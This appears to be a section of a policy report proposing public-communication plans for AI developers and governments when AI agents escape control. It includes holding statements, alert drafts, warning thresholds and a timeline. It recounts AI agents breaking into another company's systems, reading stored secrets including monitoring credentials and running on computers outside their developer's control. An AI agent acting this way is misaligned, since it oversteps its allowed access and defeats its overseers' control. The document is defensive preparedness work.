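The developer also needs a phone number that somebody answers. Information Age noted that Services Australia had access to a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, but OpenAI emailed the public inbox. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email. A developer should keep a staffed number for each country where many people use its products and call it every month to check that it works. The monthly test is a judgement, but the direct line has a precedent in OpenAI's letter to a Canadian minister, which promised direct points of contact with the country's police for cases of potential violence.

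The caller might begin with words that nobody would mistake for a routine bug report: "One of our AI agents has broken into your statistics server. It may still be there. We don't know whether it has taken personal data." The caller should also explain what any figures mean, so that nobody overlooks them the way Valencia's control room did.

Developers should normally tell affected organisations before they tell the public. Airlines follow the same principle after a crash. Their trade association, IATA (2025), trains them to notify families before releasing passengers' names. At level 4, the developer should publish even if it can't reach every affected organisation within the hour.

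Airlines are expected to communicate sooner than this plan requires. According to Influence (2025), they keep pre-cleared statements and scripts, and should start communicating within 30 minutes. EcoOnline, a software company, quotes an IATA guideline of 15 minutes for a first post. But an airline has little choice, because passengers and witnesses are already posting. An AI developer may be the only one that knows about an incident, which makes waiting more tempting, and it needs some of the hour this plan allows to work out what is happening. The four hours allowed at level 3 give victims time to shut the agent out before the incident becomes public.

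Executives may also want to wait until the stock market closes, but markets already have a procedure for important news released during trading hours. A company listed on Nasdaq must tell the exchange at least ten minutes before it publishes such news, and the exchange can halt trading. The company can give this notice and still publish within the hour. Employees who know about the incident should not trade until the company has published.

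IATA, a trade body, tells airlines that delay or hesitation may seriously damage their reputation and business, but this is advice, not a measurement. CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11 percent on the day of its outage, even though its chief executive promptly explained the problem. A developer that speaks early may still lose money, but its customers need the information either way.

### Who may publish

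A developer can avoid much of the arguing and waiting that delayed Valencia's alert by deciding beforehand who may act without asking.

| Role | Task | What this person may do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Chooses the level and runs the response | Stop the system, phone governments and victims |
| Duty communicator | Publishes statements, updates and corrections | Publish from a template once the incident lead confirms the facts |
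| Spokesperson | Answers reporters' questions | Say anything the log supports, except details on the withheld list |
| Log keeper | Records each fact and decision with its time | Refuse to alter an entry |
| Staff contact | Tells employees what has happened and where to report concerns | Send them every public statement as it goes out |
| Evaluator contact | Deals with outside evaluators | Give them the log as staff write it |

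Part of this plan resembles Google's practice. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected* describes a response with a single owner and one live document as the source of truth. Google's responders notify executives, and a developer's responders should too, but they should not wait for the chief executive to reply.

Publishing should require two people, the incident lead and the duty communicator, as Hawaii now requires two people to send an alert. The spokesperson should be a senior engineer who knows the system, like Harold Denton at Three Mile Island, and who has practised answering hard questions. A government official should take the lead in telling the public what to do. Under IATA's guidelines, as LINKS Community Center summarises them, companies should name their spokespeople in advance and put the head of communications on the crisis team.

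Lawyers will worry that an early statement could be used against the company in court. Airlines, insurers and law firms discussed the same concern at an IATA forum, according to Bizcommunity, weighing the old approach of "say nothing, do nothing, admit nothing" against newer ones. Under this plan, lawyers approve the templates months in advance, and during an incident staff fill in only times, systems, facts and protective actions.

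Companies in some other industries can act early without admitting fault. American companies generally must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that suggests a product may be dangerous, and they can report while denying that it is defective. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel, an airline's early payments to victims or their families do not count as an admission of liability. AI developers have no protection this broad. In California, a court can't treat sympathy offered to an accident victim as an admission of liability, but it can consider a statement of fault. A developer's first statement should therefore give facts and express concern, and leave the question of fault for later.

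A developer that stays silent also takes a legal risk, because courts can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about. It is still unclear how courts will apply this rule to AI agents.

Another danger is that the company plays the incident down or says nothing, as OpenAI reportedly did for weeks about the German wiki. Its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts there, according to Constantin. Under OpenAI's new framework, employees who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders, who may have the most to lose from disclosure.

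For this reason, the evaluators should get the log during the incident, hear from employees who disagree with the company, and be free to say publicly that the company has missed a deadline. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI worked with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which planned to publish their own findings. Whether evaluators should have this role during an incident is a matter of judgement, and it would work only if they had staff on call.

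Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding the law would be more durable. He is right that a company could drop a voluntary plan on the day it needs it. If the company had published its scale and timetable beforehand, outsiders could at least see that it had dropped the plan.

### A holding statement

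Suppose a developer finds an agent running on rented computers that it can't shut down, and doesn't know what else the agent has reached. Its first statement might read:

> Northfield AI: One of our AI agents is running on computers outside our control. We found this at 2:10 p.m. Pacific time. We know this is worrying. We do not yet know how many computers it has reached or whether it has taken anyone's data. We have shut down our other agents of this type and told the authorities. If you have connected a Northfield agent to your email, bank or other accounts, disconnect it now. We will not contact you to ask for a password or payment. We will report again at 6 p.m. on our status page and recorded phone line.

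The developer can make this statement before it has all the facts because the statement includes only what it already knows, says what it doesn't know, and doesn't guess at a cause. Disconnecting an agent is a minor inconvenience for most people, even if the agent turns out never to have touched their accounts. But it could do real harm in a hospital that relies on one, so the developer should phone customers like that separately.

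The statement doesn't say there is "no evidence" of harm to customers' data, because that could be true after ten minutes of looking, and many readers would take it as an all-clear. The statement also doesn't praise the company's safety team, because readers might take praise as an attempt to persuade them.

The line about passwords guards against scams like those that followed the CrowdStrike outage. Researchers have tested most of the other elements in warnings about more familiar dangers, but nobody has tested a statement like this one.

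The statement leaves out how the agent escaped, which flaw it used and how staff are tracking it, because an attacker or the agent itself could read it. If staff need ten minutes to cut off the agent's access to money or computing power, they should do so before publishing, as long as they can still meet the deadline.

Secrecy about a flaw becomes harder to justify once someone is exploiting it. OpenAI's policy allows it to publish a flaw it finds in another company's software if there is credible evidence that the flaw is being actively exploited, if the software's maker doesn't respond, or if public safety requires it. AI developers could apply the same test to their own incidents.

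Copycats are also a concern. In 1982 someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. Officials warned the public, and the manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles. Over the following weeks the US Food and Drug Administration counted roughly 270 suspected cases of product tampering and considered about 36 genuine. Publicity probably encouraged some of them, but officials had to warn people while poisoned capsules might still be on the shelves. Tampering required only the idea, but reproducing an AI agent's escape would also require the method, so withholding prompts and code should help more than withholding the news.

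The main exception to the publishing deadlines is a suspected plot to make a weapon with a model's help. The developer should phone the police at once. It should publish nothing as long as publicity would mainly help the plotter and there is nothing useful the public can do in response.

### When the company can't trust its own systems

According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents had working tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform by 12 July and had joined Hugging Face's private network. A week later, agents inside OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with that kind of access might read the messages of the people trying to stop it, or post under their names.

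The response team therefore needs a way to talk that doesn't depend on the company's email, chat or login system. The simplest option is a printed list of phone numbers and a set of phones on at least two carriers, to avoid the trouble that Rogers engineers had in 2022. Since someone can clone an executive's voice, an official who gets an alarming call should call back on a number agreed beforehand.

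For the public, the company should keep a status page with a different hosting company and separate passwords, and no AI agent should have access to it. The company should advertise the page's address before any incident, so that people can recognise a fake. It also needs a recorded phone line, and an arrangement with news agencies and government press offices to pass on its statements if the page goes down. They could also get the statements onto the radio in case the power is out.

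Staff should put a notice inside the company's own app only if they can show that the AI agent involved in the incident can't alter it. The choice of which channels to combine is a judgement, and a company would need to rehearse using them with its normal systems switched off.

### Updates, corrections and the full report

An update is useful even when nothing has changed, because people then know they haven't missed anything. After the first day, two updates a day at fixed times may be enough.

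When the company finds a mistake, the duty communicator should correct it on every channel that carried it, say plainly what was wrong and leave the original visible. Hawaii's agency posted a correction online in 13 minutes without a plan, so a company with a template ready should be able to do it in 15 minutes. OpenAI's week-long "pre-release" error endangered nobody, but telling people to take the wrong protective action might.

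The company should be slower to announce that an incident is over than to announce anything else. OpenAI's statement of 28 July read much like an all-clear while the Medicare breach was still undiscovered in its logs. An all-clear should state which systems staff have checked, which they haven't, and whether the outside evaluators agree that the incident is over.

A 30-day deadline for the full report is close to what companies have managed. CrowdStrike published its fuller account within three weeks, and international rules call for air accident investigators to produce a preliminary report on a major crash within 30 days. OpenAI took only six days longer than that in the Hugging Face case, but it hadn't promised a date, so nobody could say whether it was late. A developer that still has to withhold something after 30 days should publish the rest, describe in general terms what is missing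 and why, and give a date for reviewing the decision.

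## A proposed communication plan for governments

A developer can publish a statement about an AI incident, but only an alerting authority can send an alert to every phone in a state, so governments need their own plan to work alongside the developer's. In the United States, no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*. The plan proposed below is untested and uses the same four severity levels as the plan for developers.

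### Who should speak

No study seems to have compared the people who might lead public communication in an AI incident. The ratings here are judgements based on the polls and past emergencies described earlier.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Trust | Speed | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Depends on briefings | Divided by party | Slow, because staff must prepare and clear each statement | Widest, including national alerts in the US |
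| Emergency management agency | Strong on protective actions, weak on AI | Little measured, but familiar locally | Fast | Can send alerts |
| Cyber agency | Strong on attacks | Few people know it | Fast | Mostly advises |
| AI institute | Strong on AI models | Very few people know it | Slow without on-call staff | Almost none |
| Health agency | Strong on disease | Familiar, but divided since COVID-19 | Depends on laboratory results | Often broad in an outbreak |
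| Independent scientists | Strong, but can't see the developer's logs | Highest in polls on AI | Nobody is on duty | None |

The plan names an emergency manager to tell people what to do and a scientist to explain the cause. Emergency managers may know little about AI, but they can send an alert at 3 a.m. and know how to get medicine to people during a blackout. Scientists can't send that alert, but they explain the cause because the public trusts them most.

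| Incident | Lead speaker | Who explains the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on essential services | Emergency management director | Cyber agency |
| Agent outside its developer's control | Head of the cyber agency | AI institute and an independent scientist |
| Mass impersonation of officials | Emergency management director | The impersonated official, in person |
| Release of a biological agent | Chief medical officer | Laboratory scientists |

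The cyber agency leads on a runaway agent because the protective actions mostly concern devices, passwords and accounts. If the agent starts to disrupt water or payments, the emergency management director should take over. The director should also speak first when the cause is unknown, since people will notice that their cards have stopped working long before anyone knows why. The two speakers should appear together when one takes over from the other.

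The head of government should announce decisions that only a head of government can make, such as guaranteeing bank deposits, and then hand over to the lead speaker. Similarly, for visits to affected areas, Britain's Government Communications advises sending no minister while an incident is only looming, and the department's most senior figures only when disruption is severe and prolonged.

Leaders who take over more than this can cause delays. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the governor of each of the five Gulf states at some point took over as the state's coordinator for the spill. In Louisiana, every decision then had to go through the governor's office, which delayed the response, according to *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The federal government took ten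 days to appoint a national commander, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard, who also became its main spokesperson. Governments should choose their speakers, and two deputies for each, before an AI incident happens.

### Including the developer without letting it control the message

A joint information centre has to include the developer, which holds most of the facts, but including it may make the public think the company is in charge. BP and the government at first held joint press conferences about the oil spill. When a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner" at one briefing, the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, quickly corrected her, saying, "They are not our partner!" The joint conferences later stopped, and Allen began briefing reporters daily without the company.

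In the US Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), Allen maintained that the government had been directing BP, but that the public could not see this at first. *Communicating with the public*, a comment article in Oil & Gas Journal, suggested that BP itself might have been better off if the government had been more visible from the start.

The company and the public may also have opposite interests in a given fact. BP's potential fine depended on how much oil had leaked, and BP controlled the underwater robots that scientists needed to measure the leak. The commission's staff suggested that the government may have had particular reason to use its own or independent scientists for that estimate. In an AI incident, the equivalent facts are how many computers an agent has reached and whose data it has taken. Government experts should check both against the developer's logs.

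Excluding the company, however, would make it harder for officials to get prompt, accurate information. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that in exercises before the spill, information from industry was slow to arrive or inaccurate, because companies wanted to protect proprietary information and officials tended to keep industry representatives out of the command centre.

Under this plan, the developer sends an engineer and a communicator to the centre, in person or by video. They share the incident log and get ten minutes to check each draft. They may object to a sentence only on the grounds that it is false or would help an attacker, and the government's lead communicator decides whether to change it. This follows FEMA's *National Incident Management System Basic Guidance for Public Information Officers* (2020), which gives final approval to the incident commander, working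 with the lead information officer.

The same guidance lets each organisation keep control of information about its own programmes. The developer would therefore still publish its own statements, but show them to the centre first. Neither side could use this step to make the other miss a deadline. If they disagree about a number, the lead speaker should give both figures and explain the difference.

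Briefings should take place in a government building, with the developer's engineer there to answer technical questions. At the first briefing, the lead speaker should explain why the developer is helping and say that its help won't protect it from penalties.

A developer might still refuse to hand over its log. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would also let a government agency demand information, but it would give companies up to 24 hours to report an incident, compared with 45 minutes in the developer's plan.

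Political leaders should rehearse these arrangements too. Cabinet-level officials did not take part in the national oil spill exercise of March 2010, and a month later many senior officials had no practical experience with the plan they were supposed to follow.

### When to warn

Officials will often have to decide whether to warn people about something that probably won't happen. A simple rule for this comes from weather forecasting, where Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace it to a paper from 1952. Officials should warn when

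p > C / L

Here p is the probability of harm, C is the burden of responding to a warning, and L is the loss that a warning would avert. People bear C after a warning whether or not the harm occurs, while the expected loss from staying silent is p × L. Warning therefore leads to a smaller expected loss when p × L is more than C.

Suppose a warning would make 10 million people lose 10 minutes each, and their time is worth $20 an hour. A false warning would then cost about $33 million. If a warning would avert $2 billion of losses, the threshold for issuing one is a probability of 33 / 2,000, or about 1.7 percent. With a threshold this low, officials who warned whenever the probability was just above it would be wrong about 59 times in 60.

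A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond next time. Call the cost of that lost trust T. Officials pay it only if the warning turns out to be false, which changes the rule to

p > (C + T) / (L + T)

Suppose another emergency of the same size will follow before people regain their trust. If a false alarm now would reduce the response to the warning about that emergency by 5 percentage points, T is 5 percent of $2 billion, or $100 million.

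| Fall in response to the next warning | Cost of lost trust | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1.7% |
| 5 percentage points | $100 million | 6.3% |
| 10 percentage points | $200 million | 10.6% |
| 20 percentage points | $400 million | 18.1% |

Poor compliance doesn't raise the threshold for issuing a warning if the compliance rate stays the same no matter how often officials warn. When only half of people respond, the cost of responding and the loss averted both fall by half. The threshold rises only if false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings.

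Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modelled this for warnings that forecasters issue repeatedly. In one case, C / L was 1 percent, so the simple rule would have forecasters warn at a probability of 1 percent. But so many of those warnings would be false that only about 40 percent of people would respond. The best threshold was about 30 percent, at which about 79 percent of people would respond and the expected cost would fall by more than half. That result assumed forecasters were often very confident. When confident forecasts were rare and people hated false alarms, raising the threshold cut the expected cost by less than 5 percent.

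Roulston and Smith acknowledged that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance was poorly understood. Research on tornadoes and hurricanes suggests that false alarms cause some loss of trust, so a threshold of about 6 percent is a reasonable guess for the example above.

The rule depends heavily on which costs officials count. Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and estimated that responding to a tornado warning costs the average US firm about $12,900. If 10,000 firms stopped work at that cost, a false AI warning would cost about $162 million instead of $33 million, and the threshold would be about 8 percent even with no loss of trust.

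The rule also leaves out deaths, unless officials assign them a monetary value, and any harm the warning itself might cause, such as a crush at a pharmacy. It assumes that 10 minutes costs everyone the same amount and that officials must warn now or never, although they might learn much more by waiting 10 minutes. The biggest difficulty is estimating p, the chance that a runaway agent will shut down a payment network, because nobody has past records to base it on. Officials should write down a range for p and who supplied it, especially if the developer did.

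Governments can also take steps short of alerting everybody. In the example, they would issue a notice on the radio and the web when the probability is above 2 percent, and send a phone alert when it is above 6 percent. They should tell hospitals and banks the probability privately at any level, since some of them have so much to lose that they should act at 1 percent.

### Matching channels to failures

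| Channel | Best use | When it fails | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | Getting everyone in an area to act quickly | Mobile networks are down | A second route into the alert system |
| Radio | Regular updates during an outage | Few people have a set or know the station | A frequency that officials advertise every year |
| Television | Maps, demonstrations and sign language | The power is off | A studio with a generator |
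| Website | Details, translations and a list of genuine alerts | The internet is down or too many people visit at once | A plain page with a separate host |
| Chatbots | Follow-up questions | The incident involves the chatbot or its owner | An agreement to show official text unaltered |
| Door to door | People whom nothing else reaches | Too many homes | A list of people who depend on medical equipment |

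Officials should normally use several of these channels at once and drop one only if it may be compromised. Door-to-door warnings are much slower than the other channels. If 500 teams each visited 20 homes an hour, they would need 40 hours to reach 400,000 households. The same teams could visit 5,000 people with ventilators or oxygen machines in half an hour, though travel between scattered homes would add time.

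Bittle (2026) pointed out in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that drafting these messages with AI will help only if people take them seriously. A named official should approve every message, and officials should say so if anyone asks.

### How people can check a message

Official-looking fakes are already common. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026) describes a false advisory announcing restrictions on trail rides and bonfires, which someone made with AI and which included state seals, a forged signature and a QR code. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a spate of viral videos with made-up weather alerts for individual states. EconoTimes' *Viral Image Falsely Attributes Emergency Warning to Trump* (2026) covers a fake post from November, attributed to President Trump, that told households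 to store 90 days of supplies and withdraw cash. If millions of people obeyed an order like that, they could cause a bank run.

Digital signatures protect the path between an official and a broadcaster. US stations must reject any alert in the modern format that has an invalid signature, according to TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Releases New Digital Certificate Bundle*. Stations must also install new certificates from time to time, and a station that doesn't may be unable to authenticate a real alert. The public can't see the signature, so it doesn't help someone looking at a screenshot. A signature also proves only who sent a message, so it can't catch a false alert like Hawaii's missile warning, which the real agency sent through the real system.

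A known web page is easier for people to use. Britain lists current and past alerts on one government page, where people can check whether an alert they have received is genuine. *About Emergency Alerts* also says that the service will never send emails or ask for personal details, a rule people can remember when they are offline. But people need a working internet connection to reach the page, and a criminal can build a copy. The government must also update the page as soon as an alert goes out, or people who check quickly will conclude that a real alert is fake.

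People can also check a message against a second source. The mobile company EE tells customers to check the government page and suggests asking neighbours and friends. This works only if the second source has verified the message independently. During the Hawaii alarm, a television banner seemed to confirm a threat that nobody had verified.

Checking whether an alert is real takes time, so officials should teach people to check more carefully when acting on a fake one would do more harm. If an alert tells people to boil their water, they should do it at once, because boiling water does little harm even if the alert is fake. Before withdrawing their savings or leaving home, they should look for a second source unless they can see the danger.

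Officials can also prepare people for particular fakes. In March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky responded with his own video the same day. The fake was crude. Today anyone can make a good one, and a video like Zelensky's response would be less convincing, so an impersonated official should appear in front of reporters from several organisations, who can each confirm that the event took place.

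### Draft alerts

These three alerts are for an invented state called Arden, and each has fewer than 360 characters. The first is for a disruption of payments and phones.

> Arden Emergency Management: Card payments and many mobile phones are NOT WORKING across Arden. It may last 3 days. Money in banks is safe. Pharmacies will give you urgent medicine now and bill you later. If 911 fails, go to a fire station. Do NOT give bank details to anyone who contacts you. Next update: 11 AM on 88.5 FM.

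The alert doesn't mention AI, because the cause doesn't change what people should do. Officials can send it only if pharmacies have agreed to the arrangement and a bank regulator has confirmed that deposits are safe. Radio and television stations must carry it too, for people whose phones have lost service.

The next one answers a fake official order.

> Arden Emergency Management: There is NO order to withdraw cash. Calls and videos in the governor's voice telling you to do so are FAKE. Money in banks is safe. You do not need to go to a bank tonight. Do not scan codes or open links in these messages. To check an order, tune to 88.5 FM or ask at a fire station. Next update: 5 PM.

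An alert like this will tell many people about a fake they would never have seen. Officials should send it only when people are acting on the fake, for example by queuing at cash machines, and not just because it has many views.

The last is a correction to the payments alert.

> CORRECTION from Arden Emergency Management: Our 10:10 AM alert was WRONG about pharmacies. Only HOSPITAL pharmacies can give you medicine now and bill you later. If your medicine will run out tonight, go to one now. Others can wait. We are sorry. Next update: 11 AM on 88.5 FM.

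The correction identifies the mistake, replaces the advice and asks people who can wait to do so, which should reduce crowding. Officials can explain on the radio how the mistake happened. This openness can make people less sceptical of later messages, according to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). If a whole warning turns out to be unnecessary, officials might also describe what people gained from practising their response. A study of flood warnings summarised by PreventionWeb found that people who thought warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, but the effect was weaker among those who felt positively about false alarms.

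### The first 24 hours

Suppose Arden has 10 million people and the developer is Northfield AI, the invented company whose holding statement appeared earlier. The incident begins on a Saturday.

| Time | Northfield AI | Arden's government |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40 a.m. | Monitoring software finds an agent running on outside computers | |
| 6:10 | The incident lead chooses level 3 | |
| 6:25 | Staff phone the state and the company whose computers the agent is using | The duty officer calls back on an agreed number and opens the joint centre by video |
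| 8:15 | Engineers find the agent inside a payment company's network | The cyber agency puts the chance of a payment failure today at about 3 percent, and staff phone banks, hospitals and pharmacies |
| 8:45 | Publishes a holding statement | Publishes a notice on the web and radio |
| 9:50 | Raises the incident to level 4 | Card payments and two mobile networks fail |
| 10:10 | | Sends the payments alert |
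| 10:30 | Publishes a new holding statement | |
| 10:40 | | Learns that a pharmacy chain never agreed to bill customers later |
| 10:55 | | Sends the correction |
| 11:00 | An engineer answers technical questions | The emergency management director gives the first of the hourly briefings |
| 4:10 p.m. | | Police report queues at cash machines after calls in the governor's voice |
| 4:30 | | Sends the alert about the fake order |
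| 5:00 | | The governor and the bank regulator appear before reporters |
| 9:30 | Reports that it has cut off the agent, but outside evaluators have not yet confirmed this | Says that cards work again in most shops, but gives no all-clear |
| 5:40 a.m. Sunday | Lists the systems it has checked and those it hasn't | Publishes its log of alerts |

At 8:15 a.m. officials decide against a phone alert because the risk is 3 percent, below their threshold of 6 percent. If they sent an alert every time the risk reached 3 percent, 97 of every 100 alerts would be false. An inquiry might still criticise the decision because of what happened at 9:50. The notice and the private calls give the people with the most to lose about an hour and a half to prepare.

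The 20 minutes between the failure and the alert is a target, not a forecast. Valencia's officials took 176 minutes, and Arden's could probably do better only if they had agreed on the wording and approvals in advance. A rehearsal might reveal a mistake like the pharmacy one, since somebody would have to phone the chain.

Nobody in Arden knows who made the fake calls. The agent might have made them, or criminals might be taking advantage of the outage. The lead speaker should say that investigators don't know.

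The timeline optimistically assumes that Northfield spots its agent four hours before anything fails. If Northfield had noticed nothing, the state would have started at 9:50 without knowing the cause. The state could still have sent the same payments alert, which is the main advantage of leaving the cause out of it.

### Other countries, languages and disabilities

If the agent is running on computers in several countries, each government has to warn its own people. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad about the accident. Later that year, countries adopted a convention that requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify the countries it might affect, but no such treaty covers AI.

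Chatham House has recommended that governments draft agreements on AI crises in advance and keep diplomatic back-channels open. This plan would start smaller, with each government naming an office that answers the phone at any hour, as countries already do for disease outbreaks. The offices would call one another every month and, during an incident, share a single page of agreed facts. Governments could still give different advice, but each would have to explain the difference to its public. None should delay an urgent warning to wait for the others.

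Similar problems can arise inside a country. Tribal governments in the United States don't need a state's permission to join the alert system, but FEMA encourages them to work with their neighbours to avoid conflicting messages and too many alerts.

Officials should have people translate about 50 protective instructions in advance, such as "unplug your router" and "go to a fire station," because these mean the same whatever the cause of the incident. They should record the translations as audio and give them to the radio stations that speakers of each language use. AI can translate details that emerge during the incident, with a fluent speaker checking the translation. British phone alerts come only in English, or also in Welsh in Wales, so visitors and recent immigrants who don't read English would have to rely on other sources.

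Disabled people need the same information in forms they can use. In Britain, phone alerts give deaf and blind people a sound and vibration signal if they have enabled accessibility notifications, according to *About Emergency Alerts*. Officials should remind people of that setting before an incident. They should also put captions and a sign language interpreter on every broadcast, and use plain words that people with learning disabilities can follow.

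Governments need to book a sign language interpreter in advance. As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Manatee County had a lifeguard who knew some sign language interpret a televised briefing, and deaf viewers saw him sign about pizza and monsters.

### Safeguards against political misuse

A government that can reach every phone may be tempted to use that power for political gain. In July 2020, just before the second round of Poland's presidential election, the government's security centre texted people that voters over 60 could go to the front of the queue. The message was accurate and had a health justification during the pandemic, but critics objected because older voters tended to favour the incumbent.

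American law restricts the public alert system to tests and messages about disasters, terrorism or other threats to public safety. But a determined leader could call almost anything a threat to public safety, and people can't switch off national alerts.

Under this plan, two career officials from different agencies must approve each alert about an AI incident. Each has several deputies, so that one absent or unwilling person can't block a warning. Alerts carry the name of an agency, never a politician or party. Within 24 hours the government publishes the alert's text, the approvers' job titles, the evidence they had and their estimate of the probability, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. It also records decisions not to send an alert, since an official might suppress a warning to avoid embarrassment before an election. An auditor who reports to the legislature reviews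 both kinds of decision within 30 days.

Alerts about fakes need a stricter limit, because a leader could use one to dismiss a genuine recording of a scandal. Officials may use an alert to deny instructions falsely issued in their name, but not to deny an accusation, a news report or a remark, even if it is fake. They can deny those at a press conference, where reporters can ask for proof.
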